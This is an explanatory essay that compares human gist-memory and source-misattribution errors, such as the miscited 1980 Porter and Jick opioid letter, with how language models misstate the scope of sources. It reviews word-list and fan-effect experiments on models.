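# How language models misstate the scope of their sources, compared with human gist memory

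## Gist, exact wording and source memory in people

People use language models to find out what is in research papers, court rulings and long internal documents. Sometimes a model cites a work that doesn't exist. It can also misreport the scope of a real one by presenting a cautious finding about a small group as a general rule, presenting a side remark as the main argument, or attributing a claim to the wrong chapter. Human readers make all of these mistakes too. Psychologists attribute some of them to memory, because people tend to remember the meaning of what they read after they have forgotten its wording and where they read it. It is an open question whether this explanation also applies to language models or whether the errors only look alike. The human errors have been studied for longer and are better understood.

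### The Porter and Jick letter

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, about one for every 3,000 patients who received a narcotic. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history. The letter is about 100 words long and is reprinted in full in Quartz's *A 1980 letter shorter than this post*. Its heading, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", omits both the hospital setting and the restriction to patients with no history of addiction.

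In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) examined how later articles cited the letter. They counted 608 citations up to the end of March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters from the same months of the journal. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the letter. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that patients who take opioids seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. At least 322 articles, more than half of the total, must have done both.

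The setting mattered because doctors were by then deciding whether to prescribe long-term opioids for chronic pain. Porter and Jick had no data on such use, and Jick later said they had not followed the patients after discharge. The Association of Health Care Journalists noted in *A cautionary tale* that citations more than doubled in 1996, just as the painkiller OxyContin was coming into use. Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing prescribers' worries.

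Even writers looking back on the damage can misstate what the letter covered. *The opioid epidemic*, a 2017 review of opioids and the blood-brain barrier, describes the four patients as having well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", but none of the letter's five sentences concerns what happened to patients after they left.

The letter is an extreme case of a common problem. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which checkers had compared about 32,000 quotations in medical writing with the works cited. A quotation here is any claim credited to a source, with or without quotation marks. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and that 8.0% had major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all. One early example of a major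 error was a firm statement about memory span in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources with no mention of the syndrome. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Results vary widely around the average. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. They see no improvement since the 1980s. Their earlier estimate, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), was higher, at 25.4%, but most of the difference comes from a change in method. The newer analysis allows for articles that cite the same reference several times, and applying it to the old set of 28 studies gives 17.0%. The average counts wrong numbers and irrelevant sources as well as overstated claims.

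Not all of these errors come from memory. A writer can copy a citation from another paper without reading the original. Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, anyone who wanted to read Porter and Jick had to find the printed issue, and many who cited them probably never did. If the word "hospitalized" was already missing from the paper they copied from, their claim would be too broad even if their memory was perfect. Some people also had a motive. In 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading doctors and others about the drug's addiction risk.

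Baethge and Jergas report that 5.3% of quotations were secondary, meaning that a writer cited, for example, a review article for a result from an earlier paper. That percentage can't capture how often writers copy a reference from another paper and cite the original without reading it, because a checker can't see that they did so. The human error rates therefore measure errors in published work, which are only partly errors of memory.

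### Scope errors

A *scope error* is a mistake in reporting how much a source contains on a subject, how broadly or firmly its authors state a claim, or where in the text the claim appears. Most citations of Porter and Jick state the finding too broadly, referring simply to patients rather than to hospital patients with no history of addiction.

People can also remember a passing remark as a main topic. Describing the letter as a comparison of painkillers would be this kind of mistake, because only one of its five sentences lists the drugs involved (meperidine in two cases, Percodan and hydromorphone in one each). In longer texts, a reader may also misremember which section a claim came from. A reader who attributes a possibility to a paper's results when it appears only in the discussion has mistaken a guess for a finding.

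People can also attribute a claim to the wrong document. *The opioid epidemic* covers another study that reassured doctors, published in the journal *Pain*. It followed 38 patients who took opioids for an extended period, two of whom misused them. A person who remembered that result as Porter and Jick's would be attributing a real result to a real but wrong source. The mistake would also make the 1980 letter seem to contain evidence about long-term use, which it lacked.

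An invented source is not a scope error, and a simple misprint of a number usually isn't one either. The term "scope error" also doesn't specify a cause. Psychologists call a false report *confabulation* when someone fills a gap with something plausible, without intending to deceive. The phrase about patients leaving the hospital might be a confabulation, a careless reading, or a copy of someone else's mistake. We can't tell which from the sentence alone, and much the same is true of a single bad sentence from a language model, so telling the causes apart takes experiments.

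### Meaning, wording and origin

The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, the best-known explanation of memory errors that preserve meaning. In *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and False Memory*, they try to explain a wide variety of false memories, from the laboratory and from everyday life, by distinguishing two kinds of stored record. A *verbatim trace* is the stored surface detail of an experience, such as exact words, a typeface or a colour. A *gist trace* is its stored meaning. In an example from *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, someone who saw a bank robbery may keep the red of the robber's jacket as verbatim detail and the fact of the robbery as gist. People store both at the same time and can retrieve either without the other.

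Verbatim and gist traces have opposite effects when someone judges an item that fits the meaning of what they read but was not in it. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, give the example of a person who has read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow" and must decide whether "maple" was there too. A person who retrieves the exact words can easily reject "maple", but one who remembers only that there were some trees may well accept it. Verbatim traces become inaccessible faster than gist traces, so the theory implies that people increasingly rely on meaning alone as time passes.

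Memory for gist matures slowly through childhood, so young children should be less prone than adults to false memories that depend on seeing how items are connected. Liu and Brainerd note that researchers have reported this pattern many times. It would be difficult to explain if false memories were just the product of weak memory.

Applying this theory to the opioid story is an extrapolation, because nobody tested the doctors. The explanation would be that they remembered the gist, "addiction is rare", and forgot the detail "hospitalized". But most of the experiments use single words or short sentences, and the restriction to hospital patients is part of what Porter and Jick's letter means, not just its wording. The theory does allow for gist at several levels, from one sentence up to a whole story, so a reader could keep the top level and lose the ones below.

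Fuzzy-trace theory concerns what people store in memory. In 1993, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out a framework for *source monitoring*, which is how people decide where a memory came from. In this framework, people infer a memory's origin from its qualities. A memory feels like something that happened if it is rich in the kind of detail that usually goes with real events, and like something imagined or worked out if it mostly carries traces of the person's own thinking. *Reality monitoring* is the kind of source monitoring that separates what a person produced from what came from outside. It fails when, for example, someone mistakes their own inference from an article for a statement in it.

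*False memories in forensic psychology* explains that people are more likely to attribute a false detail to a real experience when it fits what they already know, and tend to reject a blatantly false one that they can't work into their recollection. On this account, a doctor who already believed that pain patients rarely become addicted would have had little reason to doubt a memory of reading it in a leading journal.

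The two approaches overlap, but each explains some memory errors better than the other. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, thought that fuzzy-trace theory helped explain why people wrongly recognise words related to ones they have seen, but was less useful for misinformation effects, in which a person takes in a false detail that someone else supplied after the event. In those cases the person has already encountered the false item, and the error is largely in judging where it came from. Both kinds of failure can produce a scope error, because a reader can forget the limits of a claim, or remember the claim exactly but credit it to the wrong paper.

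### The word-list task

The standard laboratory demonstration is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, named after James Deese, who published the idea in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived it in 1995. Participants study a list of about 12 to 15 words related to one missing word. For example, they might see "note", "sound", "piano", "sing", "radio" and "band", but not "music". Later they either recall the list or judge whether each of a set of test words was on it. The missing word is a *lure*, a test item that was not shown but fits the meaning of the words that were. The test also includes unrelated new words, to measure how readily people accept any word. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of unshown items that people wrongly accept as shown.

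The effect is large. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites earlier work in which people accepted the lures 81% of the time, often nearly the rate for words they had studied. When experimenters ask participants whether they "remember" the moment of seeing a word or merely "know" that it was there, lures can draw as many "remember" answers as real list words, 58% in one case. These errors occur without anyone suggesting the false word or misleading participants afterwards.

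If gist outlasts wording, memory for the list words should fade faster than false memory for the lure. Coburn, Dogra and colleagues (2021), in *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, reviewed 40 articles that tested memory after different delays. Memory for list words fell fairly consistently, but false memory for the lures showed no consistent pattern. In one experiment, participants heard five lists and recalled them immediately, a week later or three weeks later. Recall of the list words dropped with delay, while false recall of the lures stayed level. In another, both fell over the first two days, but the list words fell faster. In a third, which compared delays of two weeks and two months, recall fell for the lures but not for the list words, although participants still produced more lures than list words at both delays.

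Coburn and colleagues conclude that lures persist longer than list words. That seems a fair reading of messy results, though only as a tendency. In a version a little closer to ordinary life, participants heard songs by popular artists, with each artist's biggest hit left out. After five minutes, few people falsely recalled the hits. After a week, they recalled fewer of the songs they had heard and more of the hits they hadn't.

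### An equation for accepting a lure

Quite different states of memory can produce the same false-alarm rate. Someone might accept the lure "music" because the gist is strong, because they have forgotten the exact wording, or because they say yes to most things. Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin (1999), in *Conjoint Recognition*, proposed a model that separates these causes. Stahl and Klauer (2008), in *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm*, lay out the model's decision tree, in which the branch for a lure has three steps.

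The person may first retrieve the exact wording of the studied word that the lure resembles. Call the probability of this R. Someone who succeeds sees that the lure is a different word and rejects it. If that fails, which happens with probability 1 − R, the person may still retrieve the gist, with probability S, and the match in meaning leads to a yes. If the gist doesn't come back either, the person guesses, and guesses yes with probability b. Two of these paths end in acceptance, so:

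P(accept lure) = (1 − R)S + (1 − R)(1 − S)b

If R = 0.3, S = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the gist path contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the guessing path 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028, so the person accepts the lure at a total rate of 0.448. An unrelated new word matches no gist and calls up no studied word, so the person accepts it only by guessing, at a rate of 0.1. The person therefore accepts the lure about four and a half times as often as the unrelated word, and nearly all of those acceptances come through gist.

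The equation also shows how forgetting can make false memory worse. Suppose that after a week R has fallen to 0.1 and S to 0.5. Both kinds of memory are now weaker, yet the chance of accepting the lure has risen to 0.495. If something instead restores memory of the wording, raising R to 0.8 while S stays at 0.6, the chance falls to 0.128.

Researchers cannot observe R and S directly, so Brainerd and colleagues estimated them by giving the same test to three groups under different instructions. The first group accepts only studied words, the second accepts only new words related to the studied ones, and the third accepts both. Recollecting the exact wording leads people in the first group to reject a lure and people in the second to accept it, because they know that the word is new and related. The second group's acceptance rate for lures is therefore R plus the expression above. If both groups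 guess at the same rate, the rates in the example would be 0.748 for the second group and 0.448 for the first, and subtracting gives R = 0.3. The unrelated words give b, and the equation then gives S.

A person who remembers the gist but not the wording doesn't know whether the test word was on the list or only resembles one that was. All of the above depends on the model's assumption that such a person says yes under every instruction. Stahl and Klauer describe the evidence for this assumption as indirect, and they replace it with an extra guessing parameter in their simplified version, where one group sorts each word as studied, related or new. They also treat these models as measuring instruments rather than complete theories of memory. Later versions of the full model add a term for gist so strong that people have an illusory recollection of the lure. Setting that term to zero gives the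 equation above.

The models have worked reasonably well as measurement tools. Repeating words on the study list raised the estimate of verbatim memory for those words but did not change the gist estimates. Longer categories raised the gist estimates. Liu and Brainerd reviewed 26 articles, covering 176 experimental conditions, that used the simplified version. They judged it a reliable and valid way to separate the two kinds of memory, although its test format makes it harder for people to reject lures by recollection.

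### Rival accounts

Activation-monitoring theory explains the same illusion without a gist trace. As Alakbarova, Hicks and Ball (2021) summarise it in *The influence of semantic context on false memories*, each studied word activates its associates in a mental network, and the activation from a dozen related words adds up on the missing one. The person has in effect thought of "music" during study and later mistakes the thought for a word on the list, which is a reality-monitoring error. This account differs from fuzzy-trace theory, but the difference is hard to test with word lists because associated words usually have related meanings too. Alakbarova and colleagues note that the two theories mostly predict the same results.

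The timing of false memories gives limited evidence about their cause. People can falsely remember lures within three or four seconds, when they should still remember the exact wording, and Coburn and colleagues think associative activation explains this better than gist does.

*A Single Dimension of Memory Strength Underlies Semantic and Phonological False Memories*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, raised a more basic challenge. Lists of words that sound alike produce false memories, as do lists of words with related meanings. In earlier work, lures related in meaning drew more "remember" answers and lures related in sound drew more "know" answers, which many researchers took as a sign of two different memory processes. The new study gave both kinds of list to 227 students at an Australian university. It reproduced the pattern and showed that one process is enough to explain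 it.

One explanation is that every test word evokes some amount of memory strength. People would call a word "old" when the strength passes a threshold, and say they "remember" it when the strength passes a higher one. Lists built on meaning would evoke more strength, so more of their lures would pass the higher threshold. A model of this kind fitted the data almost perfectly. False "old" answers and false "remember" answers also rose and fell together across the tasks, as they should if one quantity drives both.

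This weakens one of the usual arguments for two processes, but it doesn't refute fuzzy-trace theory. Recent evidence points the other way. *Deep distortions in faces and places*, from November 2025, tested people with several types of question about real-world facts. The rates at which they accepted the different types were at most weakly correlated, which is harder to explain if a single strength value governs every answer. The two studies used different materials and tests, and neither is a direct reply to the other. It is still unsettled whether people have one kind of memory trace or two.

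### Five predictions

The dispute matters less for the visible pattern of errors than for its cause. If a person's mistakes about a source come from keeping its gist and losing the rest, the mistakes should show five signs:

1. People accept lures that fit the meaning more often than unrelated ones. This is the basic DRM result. For a published paper, it means that a false statement in keeping with the paper's message should get past a reader more easily than a false statement about something else.

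2. Wording fades before meaning. The review by Coburn and colleagues supports this on the whole, with the exceptions above. So do three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds in *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?*, where under some conditions the children were less likely to lose their false memories than their true ones.

3. Restoring the wording lets people reject lures. Experimenters have tested "couch" immediately after testing "sofa", the word that was really on the list. The estimate of verbatim-based rejection rose and the gist estimates stayed put.

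4. People confuse similar sources more than dissimilar ones. This follows from source monitoring: if people judge origin by the qualities of a memory, then sources that leave similar memories are hard to tell apart. Two papers on one drug by one research group should get mixed up more often than a drug paper and a novel.

5. Errors lean towards the theme. Alakbarova and colleagues had 32 students read sentences that ended in list words. Some made sense ("Stephanie lay in bed") and some did not ("Stephanie shaped in bed"). The students later accepted more lures from the themes they had read in sensible sentences. In two further experiments, sentences that pointed towards the missing word either failed to reduce errors, compared with bare words, or increased them, even though a sentence gives the reader more detail to remember.

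Some of these signs are more informative than others. Any reader who prefers plausible statements will show the first and the fifth, however good or bad their memory is. The doctors who copied a broad claim from one another made errors that leaned towards the theme, and a language model that only favoured likely-sounding text would do the same. A similar objection applies to the fourth, because almost any system that compares sources will have more trouble telling similar ones apart.

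The second and third are more informative about mechanism, because they require memory for wording to be separate from memory for meaning. An account with a single memory strength has particular trouble explaining the third, because seeing "sofa" again should, if anything, make "couch" more familiar and so harder to reject. To test a language model for the same separation, an experimenter has to vary whether the wording is available, which depends on where the model has the source.

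### Three ways a model can hold a source

A model may have a source only in its *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. *Recall from weights* means reporting a text learned in training without having the text at hand, and is the closest equivalent to a person talking about an article they read last year. The model may reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous ones, and have only the gist of others. All five predictions can apply here, but "fading" has to be tested differently because weights do not decay between conversations as human memory does. The test is whether the model learned a text's meaning without its wording, or whether further training removed the wording before the meaning.

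Some or all of the source may instead be in the *context window*, the text a model can read while it answers. When a person misstates the scope of an article that is open in front of them, the error is not a failure of memory in the ordinary sense. Similarly, if a model has all of Porter and Jick's letter in its context window and still reports that opioids rarely cause addiction, lost wording is a poor explanation, because the letter includes the word "hospitalized". Comparing answers from the model's weights with answers from text in the context window is also the most direct test of the third prediction.

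The context window often holds only parts of a document. In *retrieval*, a system searches a collection and places the passages it finds in the context window before the model answers. These passages keep their exact wording but lose the surrounding text. For example, the system may retrieve a paper's conclusion without the paragraph that says who the patients were, and the model can then quote the conclusion perfectly and still overstate its scope. No human memory experiment quite matches this situation, which is more like reading one page torn out of a report.

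Lastly, a model may work from a summary that it or another model wrote earlier. Systems that handle long tasks do this because the full sources would not fit in the context window or would cost too much to keep there. The model then has the summary's exact wording, but it can't recover what the summary left out unless the system goes back to the original. The closest human case is the doctors who relied on another paper's account of Porter and Jick. If that paper had already left out that the patients were in hospital, the doctors would have repeated the error however carefully they read it.

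## Testing models for false recognition with word lists and recombined facts

Researchers can give language models the same memory tests they give people. Several groups have put the word lists of the DRM task into a model's context window and asked which words were on them. A related test uses short facts instead of single words, and its false items combine parts of different facts. Models do much better than people on the word lists, but at least one model makes many errors on the recombined facts.

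### Word lists

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) used 12 of Roediger and McDermott's lists, each with 15 words and one lure, in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*. They prompted the model to act as a participant in a memory experiment and gave it eight of the lists, 120 words in all. The model then labelled 48 words as old or new. Of these, 24 were words it had studied, eight were the lures for the studied lists, and 16 belonged to the four lists it had not seen. In one condition, the model solved arithmetic problems between study and test.

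Cao and colleagues' main model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. It accepted every studied word, with or without the arithmetic. It also accepted 5.3% of the unrelated words and 11.4% of the lures. They call this "highly consistent" with the human effect.

Their own results support a weaker claim. GPT-4.1 did accept lures about twice as often as unrelated words, which is consistent with false recognition. But it accepted only 11.4% of lures, an average of less than one of the eight in each test, and the table gives no confidence intervals. Two smaller models with downloadable weights, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these two showed no human-like false recognition. They also cite the same lure responses as evidence that models generalise as people do, and describe the proportion as high, which is hard to reconcile with 11.4%.

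*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that people accept 70% of lures, a figure from the study that supplied its word lists. (Its appendix gives people's accuracy on the lures as 63%, which would mean that they accepted only 37%.) The paper tests six open models, each with 30 variations of the prompt so that the results do not depend on one wording. The table shows these results below those for GPT-4.1.

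| Model | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Gemma 2 9B came closest to the human pattern, accepting a fifth of the lures and no unrelated words. Qwen2 7B accepted more lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as readily, so it probably answered yes too often in general. The three larger models made almost no errors, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible to the effect.

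Tests from 2026 had similar results. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) gave 24 word lists to Qwen2.5-7B five times each, and it never accepted a lure. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 50 people on ten memory tasks. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten. One task was to spot repeated words in a long sequence, but it did not use lures chosen to fit a theme.

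### Is there a gist trace behind the correct answers?

A model that rejects lures might still have something like a gist trace. In the equation from the previous section, R is the chance of retrieving the exact wording, S the chance of retrieving the gist and b the chance of guessing yes. For GPT-4.1, the estimate of b from unrelated words is 0.053. If R were 0, an S of only 0.06 would produce its 11.4% acceptance of lures. But an S of 0.6 would give the same rate if R were about 0.82. GPT-4.1 may have almost no tendency to accept words that fit the theme, or a strong one that access to the wording usually overrides. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because every trial used the same instruction.

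One way to test models for false recognition is to remove their access to the wording of what they read. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, using models that store their context in two forms. The attention cache has separate entries for each token (a word or part of a word), while the recurrent state is a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. The researchers had a model read a word list, deleted either the cache or the state, and asked the model whether a given word had been on the list.

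Qwen3.5-4B accepted no lures when it had both its recurrent state and its attention cache, or when it had only the cache. With only the recurrent state, it accepted 87% of lures, 10% of unrelated words and 98% of the words that were on the list. Without the cache, the four main models accepted between 45% and 99% of lures. If we assume that deleting the cache sets R to 0, the figures for Qwen3.5-4B give an S of 0.86.

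This result is the closest match in these experiments to the third prediction, that people can reject lures when they regain the wording. A summary that holds the theme produces the error, which a record of the individual words prevents. The match is imperfect, however. With only the cache, Falcon-H1-7B accepted more than half of the lures and more than half of the unrelated words, which suggests a general tendency to say yes. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-27B accepted just 29% of lures and 48% of the real list words. Afendulev and colleagues also warn that deleting half of a model's stored context puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could cause some of the errors. Models that rely on attention alone have no separate summary to isolate.

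Systems that search by meaning make the same error without any deletion. They represent each word or passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for items with similar meanings. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), Barman and colleagues set the threshold for accepting a word just high enough to exclude all unrelated words, and the system still accepted 58% of lures.

Barman and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the embedding of "sleep" is exactly a weighted average of the embeddings of "bed", "rest", "tired" and the other list words. If the system computes its score by multiplying each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adding the results, then the score of "sleep" is the same weighted average of the other words' scores. If every list word scores above the threshold, "sleep" must too. Real lures are only approximately such averages, but they found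 the approximation close enough for all 24 lists.

The authors point out that 58% is close to a human rate of about 55%. This may well be a coincidence, since a second system with a different embedding model accepted only 21%, and human rates vary a lot between studies. The authors also have a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs. But the geometric argument doesn't depend on this match, and it applies to any system that judges whether it has seen something purely by similarity of meaning.

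### Facts with shared parts

John Anderson's work in the 1970s on the *fan effect* offers a closer parallel to scope errors in reports about real documents than word-list errors do. People learn facts such as "The doctor is in the park", "The doctor is in the bank" and "The nurse is in the park". The fan of an item is the number of facts it appears in, so "doctor" has a fan of two and "nurse" a fan of one. The false test statements, called foils, recombine parts of the true ones, as in "The nurse is in the bank". People take longer to judge a statement when its parts have a higher fan, and in some studies they also make more mistakes.

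Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, were the first to look for the fan effect in language models. They listed 26 facts about people and places and measured the probability that a model gave to the answers "present" and "absent". In the two models they tested this way, Mistral and SOLAR, confidence that a false pair was absent was lower when the person had a higher fan, meaning that more of the listed facts mentioned that person. They found no significant effect of fan for true pairs. They compare this to looking for a card in a deck. Someone who finds the card is sure it is there, but someone who doesn't find it may have missed it, especially if it is a common card.

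Cao and colleagues first gave GPT-4.1 lists of 32 such facts. Raising the fan from 1 to 2 reduced its accuracy from 99.1% to 91.5%. They then ran a much larger test with seven fan levels from 1 to 20. They made up names for the objects and places so that the model could not rely on familiar associations or examples from its training data. They did five runs, each with 980 true facts and 980 foils.

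The model's hit rate, the share of true facts it accepted, was 0.970 at fan 1 and 0.988 at fan 20. But its false-alarm rate, the share of false combinations it accepted, rose from 0.169 to 0.525 over the same range.

Psychologists often combine the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone can tell true items from false ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

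Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its mean, and z(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of it lies below one standard deviation above the mean. A d′ of 0 means that the person or model can't tell the two kinds of item apart. For GPT-4.1:

- At fan 1, d′ = 1.881 − (−0.958) = 2.84.
- At fan 20, d′ = 2.257 − 0.063 = 2.19.

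Sensitivity fell by a little under a quarter, but false alarms tripled because the model also became readier to say yes. The usual measure of this bias, minus the average of the two z values, went from −0.46 to −1.16, where a negative number means a lean towards yes. If the bias had stayed at its fan-1 level, the fall in d′ would have raised false alarms only to about 26%. Cao and colleagues report that d′ did not fall steadily from one level to the next, although false alarms clearly rose overall.

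They describe the highest level as having 20 objects, 20 places and 400 different true facts. But 20 objects and 20 places make exactly 400 pairs, which would leave no false pairs to use as foils. At fan 12, 240 true facts would leave only 160 pairs for what should be 240 foils. The foils may have mixed objects and places from different levels, in which case "fan 20" is only partly accurate. The rate of 0.525 and the d′ of 2.19 are therefore less certain than the general rise, which began at fan 3.

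False alarms also rise with fan in people. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, they rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, while hits did not consistently fall. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, false alarms rose from 3% to 7% between fan 1 and fan 2, but hits also fell, from 98% to 90%. GPT-4.1 had far more facts to deal with than people do in such experiments, so only the direction of change is comparable.

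### The resemblance to a wrong section label

When a model attributes a real statement to the wrong section of a document, the statement and the section both exist, but the link between them is false. The foils in the fan test also combine real parts incorrectly, whereas a DRM lure is a word that doesn't appear in the list at all. A reader who only checks whether each part of a claim appears in the document will catch an error like a lure but miss one like a foil.

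In a document, a section with forty claims has a fan of forty, and a subject that comes up in six sections has a fan of six. If the result carries over, a model should be most likely to accept a wrong label when a subject recurs throughout a document and the sections are long. This is still a hypothesis, and real documents differ from the test in important ways. Their sections have topics that can help a model place a claim, while the made-up names in the test gave no such help. A model writing a report also has to produce a label itself, not just answer yes or no to one.

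GPT-4.1 also made more errors as the test went on. Cao and colleagues asked all the questions in a run in one continuous context. Between the first 280 questions and the last 280, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 67.1% and false alarms rose from 12.7% to 64.9%. Hits rose slightly, from 95.5% to 99.0%. The model was about as likely to accept a foil after answering yes as after answering no, so it wasn't simply repeating its last answer.

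A longer context could explain this, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of context length from that of a question's position in the test, because every question adds text. Later in the test, the context also contains hundreds of earlier questions, many of which falsely pair objects and places, and these might make further false pairs seem familiar. Researchers could test length separately by asking each question in a fresh context and adding different amounts of unrelated text.

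Barman and colleagues' work has a similar problem. Qwen2.5-7B retrieved a fact from its context almost perfectly when there were fewer than 100 similar facts, but failed almost completely with 200 or more. They attribute the failure to competition between similar facts, but adding facts also makes the context longer.

### How attention could join the wrong parts

Language models retrieve information from earlier text mainly through *attention*. For each token, the model computes a query and compares it with a key for every earlier token. It turns the results into weights that add up to one, then uses them to average information from the earlier tokens. Cao and colleagues describe this as retrieval by content, because the information retrieved depends on which earlier text resembles the current text.

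In a false pair at fan 20, the object matches 20 facts and the place matches 20 others, but no fact matches both. A system that looked for one fact containing both parts would reject the pair, but one that added up the partial matches would rate it as very familiar. Psychologists call theories in which memory adds up matches this way *global-matching* models.

In a toy version of such a model, a fact adds 1 to a question's familiarity if it matches both parts of the question, and 0.02 if it matches only one. At fan 1, a true pair scores 1 and a false pair scores 0.04. At fan 20, a true pair scores 1 + 38 × 0.02 = 1.76 and a false pair scores 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. Both scores rise, so if the threshold for saying yes stays fixed, false pairs get closer to it.

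ACT-R, a long-established theory of human thinking, predicts instead that evidence for true facts should weaken as the fan increases. Each item has a limited amount of activation to spread among its facts, and the strength of its link to any one fact is S − ln(fan), where S is a constant that sets the maximum strength. Going from fan 1 to fan 20 lowers that strength by ln 20, or about 3.

Cao and colleagues measured evidence as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "old" to the probability of "new", so positive values favour "old". From fan 1 to fan 20, the average rose from about −4.7 to about 0 for false pairs and from about 6.6 to 8.3 for true facts. Both increases fit global matching better than ACT-R, although the researchers have not yet fitted either model to the data. The toy version isn't quite right either, because it keeps the gap between true and false pairs constant,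 whereas the gap narrowed in GPT-4.1.

Researchers can't examine what happens inside GPT-4.1 because OpenAI has not released its weights, but they have studied similar errors inside smaller open models. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 of these on the N-back task, where a model sees a series of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. At N = 2, the models often detected a repeated letter but got its place wrong. They typically accepted 79% of letters that had appeared one place too early or too late, but only 4% of other non-matches.

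Gong found that imprecise attention was a small part of the problem. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell almost perfectly whether a letter had appeared in the right place, even in most cases where the model answered incorrectly. The models therefore contained information about where the letter was but made little use of it when answering. Sharpening attention raised d′ by only about 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the competing letters raised it by 0.60.

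Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found something similar for pairs. Their models read eight noun-action pairs, followed by random text, and then had to name the action paired with one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, a classifier could identify the right action from the model's internal activity about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, so the right pairing was sometimes still available to the model.

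An item's position in a list is one reason models pair it with the wrong partner. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that models retrieve a paired item partly by its place in the list. In a list of 20 groups, this positional signal is precise at the beginning and end, but in the middle it spreads to neighbouring groups. Models compensate by using other signals tied to the paired words themselves.

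Newer models handle shared items better, at least in short texts. *Slot Machines* (2026) used sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", in which one word belongs with two people. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. This test is much easier than one with 980 facts in one context, so we can't infer from it how those models would do on the large fan test.

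### Testing memory with the list still in view

In nearly all of these experiments, the model had the list available while it answered, unlike people in a DRM experiment. Barman and colleagues give this as the main reason the model they tested rejected lures that people accept, and Afendulev and colleagues' deletion experiment supports this explanation. A fairer human comparison would let people keep the list in front of them, and they would presumably make few errors too.

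For the same reason, these experiments can't test the second prediction, that wording fades before meaning. The arithmetic problems that Cao and colleagues inserted give people time to forget, but for a model they only add text after an intact list. *When Context Changes* (2026), which studies how models handle statements that later ones replace, makes a similar point about comparisons with human memory, since a context window keeps both the old and new statements fully visible.

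Another drawback of the DRM lists is that they have been in print since 1995, so a model may have learned from its training data that "sleep" is the word missing from "bed, rest, awake". A correct rejection of "sleep" might then reflect knowledge of the experiment rather than careful reading.

The experiments can show confusion between items that are all present. GPT-4.1 made this kind of error on the fan test, which is the best evidence here of a weakness that the model shares with people. These were not errors of gist, because the objects and places had meaningless names and there was no theme for the model to remember or be biased towards. The errors fit the fourth prediction, that people confuse similar sources, which is one of the less informative predictions.

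To make models forget more like people, Wang and colleagues had them write up to four short notes about the material and then answer from the notes alone. The models' scores on the word-recognition task moved closer to people's, but the models did not always forget the same things people did.

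## Whether models can tell their own words from the user's

In a long conversation, the context window holds both the model's words and the user's. A model that mixes them up may report its own guess as something the user said, and an agent that works from its own notes has more chances to do so. In people, psychologists call this a failure of reality monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a standard human test of this ability for models. The models did well when they judged a word's origin immediately, but most did little better than guessing when a series of other words came in between.

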